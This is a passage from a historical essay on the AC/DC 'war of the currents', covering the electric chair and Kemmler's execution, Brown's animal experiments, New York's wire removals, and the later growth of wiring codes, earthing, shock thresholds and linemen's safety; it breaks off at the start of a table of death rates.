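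Joseph Clarke wrote to Edison that same day from the offices of the *Morning Journal*, saying that he had seen the lineman die and that the death would make Edison's views on the subject "most opportune". h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* (2023), an amateur history that draws on the newspapers, reports that neighbours collected money for his pregnant widow. Some people became afraid to ring an electric doorbell or put a key in a lock. Building owners cut the wires that crossed their roofs, and some customers threw away their telephones.

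These fears went well beyond the evidence, since nearly all the known victims had touched wires outdoors or at work. Edison's assistant Alexander Welsh encouraged the fears by warning that a man leaning on a lamp post "might be struck dead any instant" (quoted in American Heritage's *1889 one hundred years ago*). Yet most New Yorkers did not want to give up electric light. *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) describes Americans of the period as wanting such inventions but fearing their physical hazards.

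On 12 October, the mayor ordered the commissioner of public works to remove every badly insulated lighting wire. The companies switched off much of their street lighting, and more than a thousand electric lights were out on the night of 14 October, according to History News Network. The board had ordered the shutdown before Feeks died, but his death made the decision much harder for the companies to evade.

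### The court fight and the dark winter

The city's workers began to cut wires down, and the companies went to court, saying that the workers were removing sound wires along with bad ones. Judge Andrews granted an injunction. Until conduits were ready, the city had to tell a company in writing which wires were defective and give it reasonable time to repair them before taking any down.

Edison thought the judge was wrong about the companies' rights. In a 6 November letter to Jacob Herrick, he argued that the United States company had never had permission to run overhead wires, and asked whether the *Evening Post* could be persuaded to publicise this.

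In December the appeal court reversed the injunction. Van Brunt wrote that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". The companies' lawyers had conceded that a badly insulated wire was a public nuisance, and the common law had long allowed anyone to remove a nuisance that threatened life. The commissioner therefore needed no authority from the mayor or the board. A second judge, Barrett, added that requiring notice would reward companies for their negligence. Both judges said the commissioner could remove only what was dangerous and could be sued if he went further. The court did not decide whether he had already gone too far.

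The city resumed cutting down wires. *Electric Lighting*, a report in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times* in February 1890, said that the Brush company had dismissed about 500 men, that New York was preparing to return to gas, and that its public electric lighting had "utterly collapsed". The last claim was an exaggeration, but many streets did stay dark that winter. The city had too few conduits for the wires it was taking down.

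Gas from leaking mains seeped into the underground conduits, and sparks ignited it. According to the same report, one explosion threw several tons of pavement into the air. Edison had warned against burying high-voltage wires for a different reason. Two of his own underground conductors had crossed at the corner of William and Wall Streets, and the current, at only 110 volts, had melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones around it. He argued that current at 2,000 volts in a crowded conduit would spread to telephone wires and enter people's homes. He compared burying the wires to putting a nitroglycerine factory underground to make it safe.

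Edison wanted legal limits on voltage, enforced by inspectors, as with steam boilers. This would obviously have helped his business, since his own system already met the limit he suggested for DC, 600 to 700 volts, and he would have banned AC entirely. His objection to burying the wires was still reasonable in 1889, because no known insulation could hold high voltage indefinitely. But it did not justify leaving them overhead in the meantime, since the insulation was failing there too.

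### Counting the dead

Estimates of the deaths varied widely, and most of the people who made them had an interest in the result.

| Who counted | What the figure covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *Evening World*, as h2g2 reports | New York, two years to October 1889 | 2 |
| Westinghouse | One year, apparently in New York | 5 |
| Brown | The United States, 1888 | 42 |
| Edison | All deaths on record by November 1889 | nearly 100 |
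| Worcester Spy, October 1889 | Men killed by lighting wires | 2 to 3 a week |

The *Evening World*'s figure is too low, because Brown's two letters give names and dates for nine deaths in the city over those two years. The *Worcester Spy*'s rate would mean 100 to 150 deaths a year, far more than Brown found when he searched for them. Brown worked from newspapers and correspondence and thought he had found little more than half of the total. If so, about 80 people died across the country in 1888.

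Westinghouse compared five electrocutions with 87 deaths in a year from streetcars and gas lighting. This was a fair reply to people who were afraid of their doorbells, but it did not show which was more dangerous for a given amount of use, because gas lit far more homes than electricity did and streetcars carried enormous numbers of passengers. Most people accepted the risks of gas in return for light in their own rooms, whereas a passer-by could die from a wire that served somebody else. The number of wires was also growing, and the insulation on the old ones was wearing out.

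Brown's figures rose from 10 deaths in 1886 to 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and he blamed the increase on the arrival of AC. But his totals cover every kind of current, and he did not count the miles of wire in use or the people working on it. The growth of arc lighting alone would probably have increased deaths.

The 18 deaths listed in Brown's October letter give some idea of how many each type of current caused. He attributed ten to AC, three to Brush circuits, two to pulsating current, and one to either pulsating current or AC. He did not specify the current for the other two. He counted Feeks among the victims of AC, but investigators never established which company's line had killed him. Brown was working with Edison by then, so he had a motive to write "alternating" when he was unsure.

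In another letter to Edison, on 7 November, Brown claimed that high-voltage AC had killed 40 people. Edison's article that month put deaths from all kinds of current at nearly 100. The two men may not have used the same list, but if both figures are roughly right, most of the victims died from something other than AC, most likely high-voltage DC from arc machines. Good insulation would have protected people from either current, but a ban on AC would have left the DC Brush circuits in place over the street.

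## The electric chair and the contest over alternating current, 1881 to 1893

In 1881, a drunken dock worker in Buffalo, New York, took hold of an electric generator and died. Alfred Southwick, a dentist in the city, heard about the death and came to believe that the state could execute prisoners the same way. New York first executed a prisoner by electricity in 1890, using a generator built by Westinghouse's company. Edison's company, a competitor, had helped pay for the generator and stood to gain if the public associated Westinghouse's current with executions.

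### From an accident to a law

Southwick first worked with a physician, George Fell, and the Buffalo branch of the ASPCA, an animal-protection society, and they killed hundreds of stray dogs by electricity. In articles of 1882 and 1883, he proposed that electricity should replace the gallows and that the prisoner should be strapped into something like a dentist's chair. State politicians were receptive because hangmen had botched several executions. In 1886, Governor David Hill appointed a commission to look for a better method, whose members included Southwick, Matthew Hale and Elbridge Gerry. In June 1888, The Weekly Telegraph's *Killed by Lightning* described Gerry as a millionaire philanthropist, known in New York as president of a society for preventing cruelty to children.

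In a letter to Edison of 8 November 1887, Southwick asked what strength of current would kill in every case, and what the machinery would cost a prison that had no electricity. He thought a chair with metal arms, wired to send current across the chest, would be enough. Edison apparently refused to help, since Southwick wrote again on 5 December, hoping he would change his mind. Southwick argued that capital punishment was likely to continue whatever the two of them thought of it, and that Edison's reputation would help persuade the legislature.

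Edison replied to Southwick on 19 December 1887 that he would gladly join an effort to abolish the death penalty, but that while it existed the state should use the most humane method. He recommended electricity, specifically the "alternating machines" that Westinghouse made. The equipment would cost about $2,500. He claimed that even the slightest contact with this current killed instantly, and cited New Orleans, where it had killed two men in the past six months and injured others, though the survivors were evidence against his claim.

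The commission recommended electricity in 1888 and Hill signed the law that June. The law did not specify the kind of current, the voltage or the apparatus. When an official asked Edison how best to carry it out, he suggested hiring out criminals as linemen to New York's electric lighting companies.

Southwick published the idea of the electric chair about five years before he wrote to Edison, whom people often credit with inventing it. Historians usually credit Edwin Davis, the electrician at Auburn prison, with building the first one. Edison recommended using alternating current, lent his laboratory for experiments and testified that the current would kill.

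### What Edison feared and what he sold

Edison thought AC was dangerous before he said so in public. In 1886, according to Time's *The great man regards his most famous invention*, he wrote to one of his executives that Westinghouse would "kill a customer within six months" of installing a system of any size. Because the remark was private, it is better evidence of what he believed than anything he wrote for the newspapers. Still, he had a reason to discourage his colleagues, some of whom wanted the company to adopt AC. In notes for Edward Johnson that November, he gave them another reason to be wary, calculating that an AC generator could not be more than 70% efficient.

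Elihu Thomson also considered AC too dangerous for homes, although his company, Thomson-Houston, sold AC systems. He held off installing it in homes until he had a safer transformer. His company lost sales by waiting, so his caution is more persuasive than Edison's.

By the end of 1887, little more than a year after opening his first commercial AC power station, Westinghouse had 68 of them, and Edison had 121 DC stations. The price of copper was rising, and Edison's salesmen kept losing contracts to cheaper AC systems. Early in 1888 the Edison Electric Light Company responded with *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Co.*, a pamphlet of more than 80 pages made up of five "cautions" to investors. The first two concerned patents and competitors' guarantees, and the third argued that AC was a bad investment. The fourth, about two pages long, concerned danger to life.

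The company used Edison's 70% figure to make AC look wasteful. It estimated that a DC station lost 14.7% of its power and an AC station 35.3%, a difference of 20.6 percentage points. Twenty of those points came from the assumption that DC generators were 90% efficient and AC generators only 70%. So almost all of the estimated difference came from a fault that better generators later removed.

The company's argument about danger was better. It pointed out that a transformer kept the high voltage in the street wires from reaching the customer only while the insulation between its two coils held. If lightning or damp broke down the insulation, that voltage could reach a lamp fitting without any visible sign, and a person standing on a wet floor might switch on the lamp and receive a thousand volts. This was a real hazard of AC, even without overhead wires, and Edison's system did not share it.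 But the company also claimed that there had "never" been a death from its own current, which was weak evidence of how safe it would be as more people used it, and predicted that legislators would soon abolish high-voltage systems.

### Brown's 300-volt limit

Harold Brown proposed safety rules in a letter to the *New York Post* in June 1888, after that spring's street deaths. For arc lighting, he wanted waterproof insulation, no more than fifty lamps on most circuits, and devices that would shut off the generator as soon as a wire made contact with the earth. These rules were sensible, and an automatic cut-off would have saved some of the known victims. Brown thought only the word "damnable" could describe the danger of AC, and he asked for it to be limited to 300 volts.

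Fifty arc lamps at about 50 volts each need 2,500 volts. Brown would therefore have let companies run DC through the streets at more than eight times the voltage he allowed for AC. AC is more dangerous than DC, but only by a factor of three or four.

His limit would also have removed the main reason for using AC. If a company accepts the loss of a fixed share of its power in the wires, then:

weight of copper is proportional to power × distance² ÷ voltage²

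Reducing the voltage from 1,000 to 300 would therefore multiply the copper needed by (1,000 ÷ 300)², or about 11. A company could legally have kept its AC system, but it would have had little reason to do so.

Brown took his proposal to New York's Board of Electrical Control. Other engineers, some of them Westinghouse employees, objected that he had no experiments to support it. They cited electricians who had survived AC shocks of up to 1,000 volts, though these cases showed only that such shocks were not always fatal. George Westinghouse had meanwhile written to Edison on 7 June. According to The Westinghouse Legacy's *Letter from Westinghouse to Edison*, he disdained the idea of joining a trust with Edison's company but suggested that the two firms could cooperate in other ways. Edison replied that his laboratory work took up all his time.

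### The animal experiments

Brown set out to get the evidence he lacked. Edison gave him equipment, space in his laboratory at West Orange, New Jersey, and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. Brown paid local children to bring him stray dogs. After experimenting in the laboratory, he held three demonstrations for invited audiences in 1888.

| Date and place | Animals | What Brown did | What was missing |
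|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July, Columbia College | One dog | Gave it DC shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, then killed it with AC at about 300 volts | A dog that had received only AC |
| 3 August, Columbia College | Three dogs | Killed them with AC at about 300 volts | Similar dogs that received only DC |
| 5 December, West Orange | Calves and a lame horse | Killed them with AC at about 750 volts | Large animals that received DC |

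Many people at the first demonstration shouted for Brown to stop, and others walked out. Critics objected that the DC shocks had probably weakened the dog before the AC killed it. In a letter to the *Electrical Review* of 7 September 1888, Kennelly conceded that one critic's comments on what could be deduced from the test were "undeniable". The August demonstration answered part of this objection by showing that 300 volts of AC could kill a dog that had not already received a series of shocks.

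To compare AC and DC properly, Brown would have needed to assign similar dogs to each at random, place the electrodes in the same positions and give shocks of the same length. He would also have needed to report the current through each animal, which depends on the skin and the electrodes as well as the voltage. Opponents later accused Brown of hiding that he had used a weaker current in his DC tests. He was right that AC is more dangerous than DC at the same low voltage, but his public demonstrations could not show by how much. They also had little bearing on the wires over New York, where the voltage was high enough for either current to kill.

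Brown staged the December demonstration for the Medico-Legal Society, a group of doctors and lawyers working out how to apply the execution law. The chairman of its committee, Frederick Peterson, had assisted Brown at Columbia. In November, the committee had recommended 3,000 volts without choosing between AC and DC, and some members had objected that dogs were smaller than people. After Brown killed the calves and the horse, with Edison and the press watching, the society recommended AC at 1,000 to 1,500 volts. The tests were reasonable evidence that AC could kill a large animal, but Brown had not tried DC on one, so they left open whether DC could do the same.

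### Brown's ties to Edison's company

In a letter to the *New York Post* on 10 December 1888, Westinghouse complained that reports of the experiment would mislead the press and injure "very extensive vested interests". He also accused Brown of working for Edison. In a letter to the *New York Times* of 18 December, headed "An Electrical Duel", Brown denied that he worked, or had ever worked, for Edison. He challenged Westinghouse to take shocks of AC while Brown took DC at the same voltage, with the voltage increasing until one of them gave up. Westinghouse declined. Brown would probably have won, since AC is harder to endure than DC at low voltage, but the result would not have shown how dangerous either current was at 2,000 volts.

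Brown may have told the truth about never being an employee, but he had depended on Edison's company since the summer. On 4 August 1888, he wrote to Kennelly that it was "just as well" that no Edison man had attended the previous day's demonstration. He also asked Kennelly to consult a Mr Hastings about returning the apparatus. Francis Hastings was the treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company.

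In March 1889, the state asked Brown to supply the electrical equipment for executions. He wanted Westinghouse generators. Thomson-Houston, whose president did not want its own equipment associated with the death penalty, obtained three by trading new machines of its own. On 13 May, Brown told Edison that Edison's note to Johnson had enabled him to arrange the matter, and that the state now had its "Westinghouse execution dynamos".

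The *New York Sun* exposed the arrangement in August 1889 by publishing letters stolen from Brown's office. They showed that Edison's company had given him $5,000 to buy the generators and that Hastings had asked him to send pamphlets against AC to every legislator in Missouri, at the company's expense. Edison and Kennelly had also coached him before he testified in court. Brown replied that exposing Westinghouse was like exposing a grocer who sold poison as sugar, but this did not explain why he had concealed who was paying for the campaign.

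In a letter to Westinghouse of 4 April 1889, Brown also cited New York's adoption of AC for executions as a reason to reject the claim that the current was safe. But he had helped to persuade the state's advisers to choose AC, so their choice was not independent evidence. In another letter to Edison that May, he described the state's purchase of the generators as a result of his work. In the April letter, he also wrote that a Westinghouse electrician called Stillwell had publicly admitted knowing of at least three deaths from the company's current. If Brown reported this accurately, it was stronger evidence than the state's choice because the admission came from Westinghouse's side.

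Brown's larger counts were less reliable. When he blamed Westinghouse's systems for 30 deaths, the *Electrical Engineer* investigated and could attribute at most two of them to Westinghouse. Even two deaths undercut Westinghouse's claim that its current was safe, but Brown's exaggeration made it easier for the company to dismiss him.

### The Kemmler case

William Kemmler, a street merchant from Buffalo, murdered Tillie Ziegler in March 1889 and became the first person sentenced to die under the new law. Newspapers debated what to call the punishment, and one of Edison's lawyers favoured the verb "Westinghoused". Kemmler appealed, arguing that the punishment was cruel and unusual. His lawyer, Bourke Cockran, was expensive and politically connected, and many people assumed Westinghouse was paying him.

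At hearings that began on 9 July, any claim about how reliably AC killed applied to both prisons and streets. If it killed quickly every time, it was suitable for executions but alarming in a city, whereas if people often survived it, it seemed less dangerous in the street but using it on a prisoner might amount to torture. Cockran argued that AC was unreliable, called witnesses who had survived shocks, and attacked Brown's experiments and credentials. Edison testified that 1,000 volts of AC would easily kill any man, and many people believed him.

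Judge Edwin Day rejected Kemmler's appeal on 9 October 1889, two days before John Feeks died in overhead wires in Manhattan. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene the following May.

The state executed Kemmler at Auburn prison on 6 August 1890. After the first shock, witnesses saw that he was still breathing, so the technicians built up the voltage and shocked him again. Accounts usually give about 1,000 volts for 17 seconds, followed by about 2,000 volts for a minute or more, though some put the first voltage higher or the second shock at several minutes. These voltages are inexact because a generator's voltage drops when it delivers current, so the intended voltage, a reading taken before the shock and the voltage across Kemmler's body could all differ. The eight minutes that many accounts say he took to die was probably the length of the whole procedure, including the wait between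 shocks.

One reporter called it "an awful spectacle, far worse than hanging". Westinghouse said they would have done better with an axe. Edison had told Southwick that the slightest contact killed instantly, but a shock lasting 17 seconds had not.

The reason may be that the heart responds differently to moderate and strong currents. A moderate current can cause ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal within minutes, but a stronger one can hold the whole heart in a single contraction, and the heart may start beating again when the current stops. Most experts in 1890 thought that electricity killed by damaging the brain. Researchers did not establish until 1899 that it killed mainly through its effect on the heart.

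### Edison's article and Westinghouse's reply

On 14 October 1889, three days after Feeks died, Lloyd Bryce, editor of the *North American Review*, telegraphed Edison to ask for 300 or 400 words by Thursday on how to avoid the dangers of electric wires. Bryce wanted the article quickly because he thought that by a later issue the public would probably have forgotten too much to give even Edison's words their full weight. Edison confirmed the same day that he would write it himself.

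In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison ranked the currents in use by danger, from his own low-voltage DC up to AC, which he said killed instantly at 1,000 volts or more. He blamed changes in voltage and suggested that the danger was probably proportional to their size. By his figures, a 2,000-volt arc circuit normally varied by about 300 volts, while a 2,000-volt AC circuit swung from 2,000 volts in one direction to 2,000 in the other, a change of 4,000. If he was right, AC was about 13 times as dangerous as arc current. The actual ratio between AC and steady DC at low voltage is only three or four, and his theory makes the deaths on arc circuits hard to explain.

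Edison also wrote that nobody could stand 15 volts of AC if it was applied in the most effective way. This may be roughly true, because with wet electrodes 15 volts could drive about 0.015 amperes through a person, enough to lock the muscles painfully.

Edison had a better case for capping voltages than for banning AC. High-voltage wires over crowded streets were dangerous, as the deaths in New York proved. But the low-voltage side of an AC system was no more dangerous than currents Edison accepted. His company had said in its pamphlet that its competitor's lamps ran at 60 volts. If AC is three or four times as dangerous as DC, 60 volts of AC is very roughly comparable to 180 to 240 volts of DC, and Edison considered DC harmless up to 200 volts. The main dangers were the street wires and failed transformers. Legislators could have required better insulation and safer transformers for AC and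 also dealt with high-voltage DC.

Westinghouse answered in the same magazine with "A Reply to Mr. Edison". According to The Westinghouse Legacy's *Electric Lighting Can Be Made Safe*, the *New York Times* reviewed the two articles together on 1 December 1889. Someone on Edison's side wrote a satire of the reply, which the Edison archive keeps with a telegram from Samuel Insull, one of Edison's managers, to Alfred Tate. The satirist invented much of the dialogue, but the arguments he attacked are recognisably Westinghouse's.

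One argument was that Westinghouse had five times as many central stations as any other company, and that the public would not buy an unsafe system. This argument was weak, because a town or a lighting company chose the system, while linemen and passers-by bore much of the risk. Another was that the transformer completely separated the street current from the customer's, and that there was no record of the customer's current injuring anyone. The satirist answered by citing a plumber killed in Dallas and a labourer killed in the Hudson River tunnel. He gave no proof of either case, but he was right that the transformer's coils had only ordinary insulation between them. The safety of a house supplied with AC depended on that insulation, and Westinghouse had good reason to improve it.

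According to the satirist, Westinghouse said that DC had killed Feeks. The satirist blamed Westinghouse's own current, but neither side had proof. The satirist also mocked Westinghouse for admitting that his current could kill after writing in December 1888 that a healthy man could take 1,000 volts of AC without lasting harm. If Westinghouse did write that, it was dangerous advice, because some people survived such shocks but nobody could count on it.

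Edison assured his readers that he had protested when his company bought patents for an AC system, and that it would never sell one with his consent. But while he was urging the public to prohibit AC, he was privately helping his company to copy Westinghouse's system. On 30 October 1889, he advised the Edison General Electric Company by letter that it needed an alternating system that followed Westinghouse's "as closely as possible". In September, Insull had arranged by telegram for the engineer Gisbert Kapp to show Edison another AC system. Edison did not control the merged company, and he may have been preparing for a decision that he opposed but could no longer prevent.

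The overhead wires were still dangerous. Edison, Brown and Thomson were correct that high-voltage AC could kill, and Edison and Brown served the public by describing the bad insulation. The commercial interest behind their campaign shows most clearly in the remedies they proposed, which would have crippled AC and left Edison's own network untouched. A legislator could have accepted their evidence and still asked engineers with no stake in either system to write the rules.

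### Why alternating current won

The campaign had some effect on officials. Brown wrote in November 1889 that New York's Health Department had recommended limiting AC to 260 volts, and restrictions nearly passed in Ohio and Virginia. But cities kept buying AC because it was much cheaper over long distances. By the copper rule above, carrying the same power over the same distance with the same loss takes about one twenty-first as much copper at 1,000 volts as at 220 volts, the highest voltage in Edison's New York network. An AC company still had to pay for transformers, so DC could compete in a dense city centre, but not in a spread-out town or where the power came from a waterfall miles away.

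AC also lost some of its early disadvantages. In 1888, Westinghouse's engineer Oliver Shallenberger developed a meter that could measure how much AC a customer used. Edison's company had correctly told investors in its pamphlet that AC lacked a good motor, but that same year Westinghouse bought the rights to Nikola Tesla's AC motor. Although a shortage of money delayed work on the motor, a company could now plan to sell AC for factories as well as lamps.

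Edison's companies merged into Edison General Electric in 1889, and some of its local companies began to add AC. In 1892, Edison General Electric merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which controlled about three quarters of the American electrical business and had no reason to attack AC. In 1893, Westinghouse supplied the power for the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago and won most of the contract for the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls. Some places kept DC much longer, and New York's last DC utility service closed in 2007.

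AC remained dangerous after it won out over direct current. Franklin Pope, an engineer who had argued for AC in the 1880s, died from an accidental AC shock in 1895.

An elephant called Topsy was electrocuted on 4 January 1903 at Luna Park, an amusement park under construction on Coney Island, more than ten years after the merger that ended the contest. She had killed a spectator in 1902, and the park's owners decided to kill her. Edison's film company filmed her death and released the 74-second film thirteen days later, which probably explains why many people wrongly believe that Edison electrocuted her to discredit Westinghouse.

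## How electricity was made safer, 1881 to the present

Fire insurers in New York wrote rules for electric wiring in 1881, eight years before the lineman John Feeks died in the wires over Manhattan. Insurers lost money when a building burned, while the loss from a lineman's death usually fell only on his family, and buildings got protection sooner than linemen did. Engineers and insurers added later controls one at a time, often after working out how a particular kind of accident happened.

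### The insurers' rules

In May 1881, Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his lighting was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". According to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a textbook that quotes the letter, New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year. The usual account is that they occurred among 65 textile mills. Several companies were lighting mills by then, so the fires do not show that Edison's wiring was at fault, but no electrical system is free from all danger of fire.

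The board adopted its rules that October. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints them with a short history that Jim Lynett, an official of the fire underwriters, wrote around 1950. Wires needed two coats of insulation, and arc-light wires had to run at least eight inches apart. Arc lamps needed glass globes, closed at the bottom, to catch burning bits of carbon. Every building that took current from outside needed a switch where the wires came in. The wires also had to have 50% more conductivity than the lamps required, which reduced the heat they gave off:

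heat per second = current² × resistance

Raising a wire's conductivity by half lowers its resistance by a third, so the same current produces a third less heat. Applicants had to send the board three feet of the wire and an electrician's certificate stating how much current it could carry. The board evidently checked installations too, because in May 1883 Edison asked it for a copy of the form it used when it approved a company's wiring.

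The board could not make laws, but insurers could charge less for buildings that met the rules and refuse to cover the others, much as Hartford did with boilers. Pressure from insurers sometimes worked where governments had failed. In Georgia Tech's *Fears, Promises, and Emerging Tech*, the historian Gloria Calhoun describes how Montreal's leaders tried for 30 years to get overhead wires moved underground. The wires blocked firefighters from reaching burning buildings, but the city began to act only when fire insurers threatened to stop offering casualty insurance in the city centre.

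In Britain, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians issued the first rules in 1882. These were also about preventing fires, as their title stated. The society's successor still helps to publish the British wiring regulations.

American insurers and lighting companies then wrote competing codes. By 1895 five were in use, so one inspector could reject wiring that another would approve. In March 1896, 23 people met in New York to agree on a single code. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* lists insurers, architects, fire engineers, telegraph companies, General Electric and Westinghouse among those represented. The National Electrical Code of 1897 set rules for both AC and DC, a better response to the danger than Edison's proposal to ban AC, his competitor's current. Lynett notes that the code had no legal force of its own, but cities and other public authorities adopted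 it as their standard.

Good wiring offered limited protection if the switches and sockets were badly made. In 1894, William Merrill founded the testing organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers' supplement to the 1899 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* listed approved fittings, so that wiremen would know in advance what an inspector would accept. Product testers and the code's writers worked closely together. NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019) notes that Dana Pierce, who chaired the committee for the 1920 edition, became UL's president three years later.

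A weakness of this system was that manufacturers came to pay for the tests, as steamboat owners had once paid their inspectors. But insurers who relied on UL's list still had to pay for the damage if an approved switch failed and caused a fire, so they had good reason to watch for careless testing.

### Fuses, insulation and earthing

A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows through it, breaking the circuit before the wire inside the wall gets hot enough to start a fire. A circuit breaker does the same job with a switch that someone can reset.

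A fuse gives almost no direct protection against shock. At 120 volts, a person with a resistance of 1,000 ohms carries 0.12 amperes, which can kill but is less than a hundredth of the current needed to melt a 15-ampere fuse.

Insulation keeps people from touching live metal. Manufacturers replaced the absorbent coverings of the 1880s with better rubber and later with plastics. But any insulation can wear out or get cut, so engineers also needed protection that would work after it failed.

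Earthing, which Americans call grounding, protects people when a fault makes an appliance's metal case live. When a live wire comes loose in a washing machine and touches the case, an earth wire gives the current a low-resistance path back to the supply. If the whole path has a resistance of 1 ohm, 120 volts drives 120 amperes through it and the fuse melts almost at once. If a corroded connection raises the resistance to 20 ohms, only 6 amperes flow, the fuse does not melt and the case stays live. Earthing therefore depends on a connection that the owner seldom sees and may never test.

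Engineers also began to earth one of the wires on the customer's side of the transformer. This reduced the danger from failed transformers, which Edison's company had pointed out in 1888. The earthed wire gives stray current a path to the ground and keeps the house wires much closer to their normal voltage. But it also means that someone standing on the ground can get a shock from touching a single live wire. Insurers at first objected because they feared fires, and the American code did not require earthing for most house supplies until 1913.

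### How much current a person can survive

In 1899, Jean-Louis Prevost and Frédéric Batelli, working in Geneva, showed that a fairly small current could make a dog's heart fibrillate. This explained how people could die from a shock that left hardly a mark. They also found that a much stronger shock could stop the fibrillation, but no surgeon saved a patient this way until 1947.

A current below the fatal level can lock a hand around a live wire, because the muscles that close the hand are stronger than those that open it. While the person holds on, their skin gets wetter and the current can rise enough to kill them.

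Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, measured this "let-go" current in the mid-twentieth century. Electronics World's *Mac's Service Shop* (1969) reports that he and a colleague, Lee, tested 134 men and 28 women. *History of the GFCI*, an informal account on an electricians' forum, describes the method. Each volunteer held a wire, put a hand on a brass plate to complete the circuit, and tried to drop the wire. Dalziel then repeated the test with more current. When the shock became too unpleasant for volunteers to keep their hand on the plate, assistants held it there. The test continued until the volunteer could not let go of the wire.

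A handbook from Hubbell, a maker of electrical equipment, gives thresholds based on Dalziel's research, in milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere) of ordinary American AC:

| Effect | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Slight tingling | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Painful, but the person can still let go | 9 | 6 |
| Average limit for letting go | 16 | 10.5 |
| Severe pain and difficulty breathing | 23 | 15 |
| Possible fibrillation from a shock of 0.03 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 |

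The published figures are not exact. LibreTexts' *Electric Shock Data* compares two tables of Dalziel's results, one giving a let-go limit for men of 16 milliamperes and the other 20. An average is also a poor safety limit, because about half the volunteers lost control at a lower current. The 9 and 6 milliamperes in the second row are more useful, since nearly everyone could still let go at those levels. But Dalziel's volunteers were mostly young and healthy, so his tests could not establish what was safe for small children or frail old men.

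The fibrillation figure is less certain still. Dalziel could not give volunteers potentially fatal shocks, so he estimated the human limit from experiments on dogs, pigs and calves. He concluded that the danger depended on how long the shock lasted:

current needed for fibrillation is proportional to 1 ÷ √duration

A shock that lasts a hundred times as long is equally dangerous at a tenth of the current. If 1,000 milliamperes is dangerous after 0.03 seconds, 100 milliamperes is dangerous after 3 seconds.

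A residual-current device protects people by making the shock very short. In a sound circuit, the current flowing out through one wire equals the current returning through the other. The device compares the two and opens the circuit if less current returns, as happens when some of it passes through a person to the ground. American devices for protecting people, called ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs), trip at a difference of about 5 milliamperes, and the usual European ones at 30. The 5-milliampere level is older than Dalziel's tests, although his results support it.

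A person protected by a residual-current device still gets a shock, but the device cuts off the current within a few hundredths of a second. By Dalziel's rule, a current of 120 milliamperes becomes dangerous after about two seconds. The device cannot help someone who touches both wires while standing on a dry floor, because the current returns through the second wire and the device detects no difference between the current going out and coming back.

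A case in the *Construction eTool* from OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, shows why one layer of protection may not be enough. A worker whose clothes were soaked with sweat was installing metal ducts with a double-insulated drill, which has a second layer of insulation in place of an earth wire. He touched bare conductors on one of the cords supplying the drill, and the drill's insulation could not protect him from a fault in the cord. A residual-current device would probably have saved him, but the circuit had none.

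### Linemen and their union

House wiring rules did little for linemen, who worked on the supply lines outside. In 1890, many worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and employers kept wages down by hiring untrained men. In 1891, ten delegates met in St. Louis and founded the union now called the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW).

According to IBEW's *The Pension Story* (2025), insurance companies would not cover electrical workers at any premium, so the union set up its own death benefit of $50. These refusals put no pressure on employers to make the work safer, whereas fire insurers gave mill owners a reason to improve bad wiring by charging more for it.

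The union also required apprentices to train for at least three years under an experienced worker. IBEW's *History & Structure* (2024) credits this system with improving the safety record in the 1890s but gives no figures, and says that many early members were unskilled because officers had little time to enforce the rules. Safety was not the union's only motive, since limiting the number of apprentices also helped to keep wages up. The training surely helped, because a new man could not tell by looking which wires would kill him, but it could not remove the danger. Henry Miller, the union's first president, had worked on lines for about twenty years when a shock threw him from a pole in Washington in July 1896. IBEW's *Remembering Henry Miller* (2026) gives the voltage as 2,200.

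### Did half of all linemen die on the job?

The union's history says that in some areas the mortality rate for linemen was "one out of every two hired", but cites no source. Dean's *When It Comes to Safety, We Owe It to Each Other* (2021) says that half of the linemen hired in some parts of the country could expect to die at work. Noble's *Honoring Our Linemen* (2026) makes the much weaker claim that as many as half were "disabled or killed". Lowell Corporation's *The Evolution of the Lineman* puts the deaths at about one in three, and Guy's *IBEW* puts them at one in four of all electrical workers.

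The claim also needs a time period. If half of the linemen died over a 20-year career, about 3.4% must have died each year, because 0.966 to the 20th power is about 0.5.

The union's finances provide a rough check. Members at first paid the national union $1.20 a year, and it paid $50 when a member died. Even if it had spent all of this income on death benefits, it could have covered only 24 deaths a year per 1,000 members. The claimed death rate of one in two implies 34, before counting deaths from illness. The union also had to pay a secretary and print a journal, yet the secretary's ledger shows that it met its obligations in the first years. The check is imperfect because the union borrowed money, raised its dues and included wiremen who worked indoors, but it makes the claimed rate very unlikely for the membership as a whole.

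*Statistics of Industrial Accidents in the United States* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1923) records a warning from Frederick Hoffman, who compiled accident figures for the federal government in 1908 and 1914, that no complete statistics existed. His rough estimate for 1913 was 2.25 deaths per 1,000 electricians in light and power, about three times the rate for working men in general. At that rate, about 4% of these electricians would die in 20 years. Linemen were in more danger than other electricians, but even if their rate was three times this estimate, about one in eight would have died over the same period.

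A claim about "some areas" is harder to rule out. If two of a small company's four linemen died, the figure was correct for that company but is weak evidence about the trade as a whole.

The figure may also have begun as a different statistic. Some time before 1921, according to IBEW, the union studied its members' deaths and found that electrocution and other hazards of the industry had caused more than half of them. If 100 out of 5,000 workers die in a year, 55 of them from their work, the job caused more than half of the deaths but killed only 1.1% of the workers. Somebody could easily have mistaken half of the deaths for half of the men, though this is only a guess.

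Linemen's work is still dangerous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 19 to 24 deaths a year per 100,000 power-line workers between 2011 and 2015. At that rate, about one in 240 would die over 20 years. The rate is roughly a tenth of Hoffman's for electricians, and the improvement for linemen alone was probably larger.

### The long-run death rate

National figures are poor before 1933, when the federal system for registering deaths first covered every state. The first row below uses Harold Brown's count for 1888 and the higher estimate based on it. The other rows use approximate totals from death certificates.

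| Year | American deaths from electric current | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
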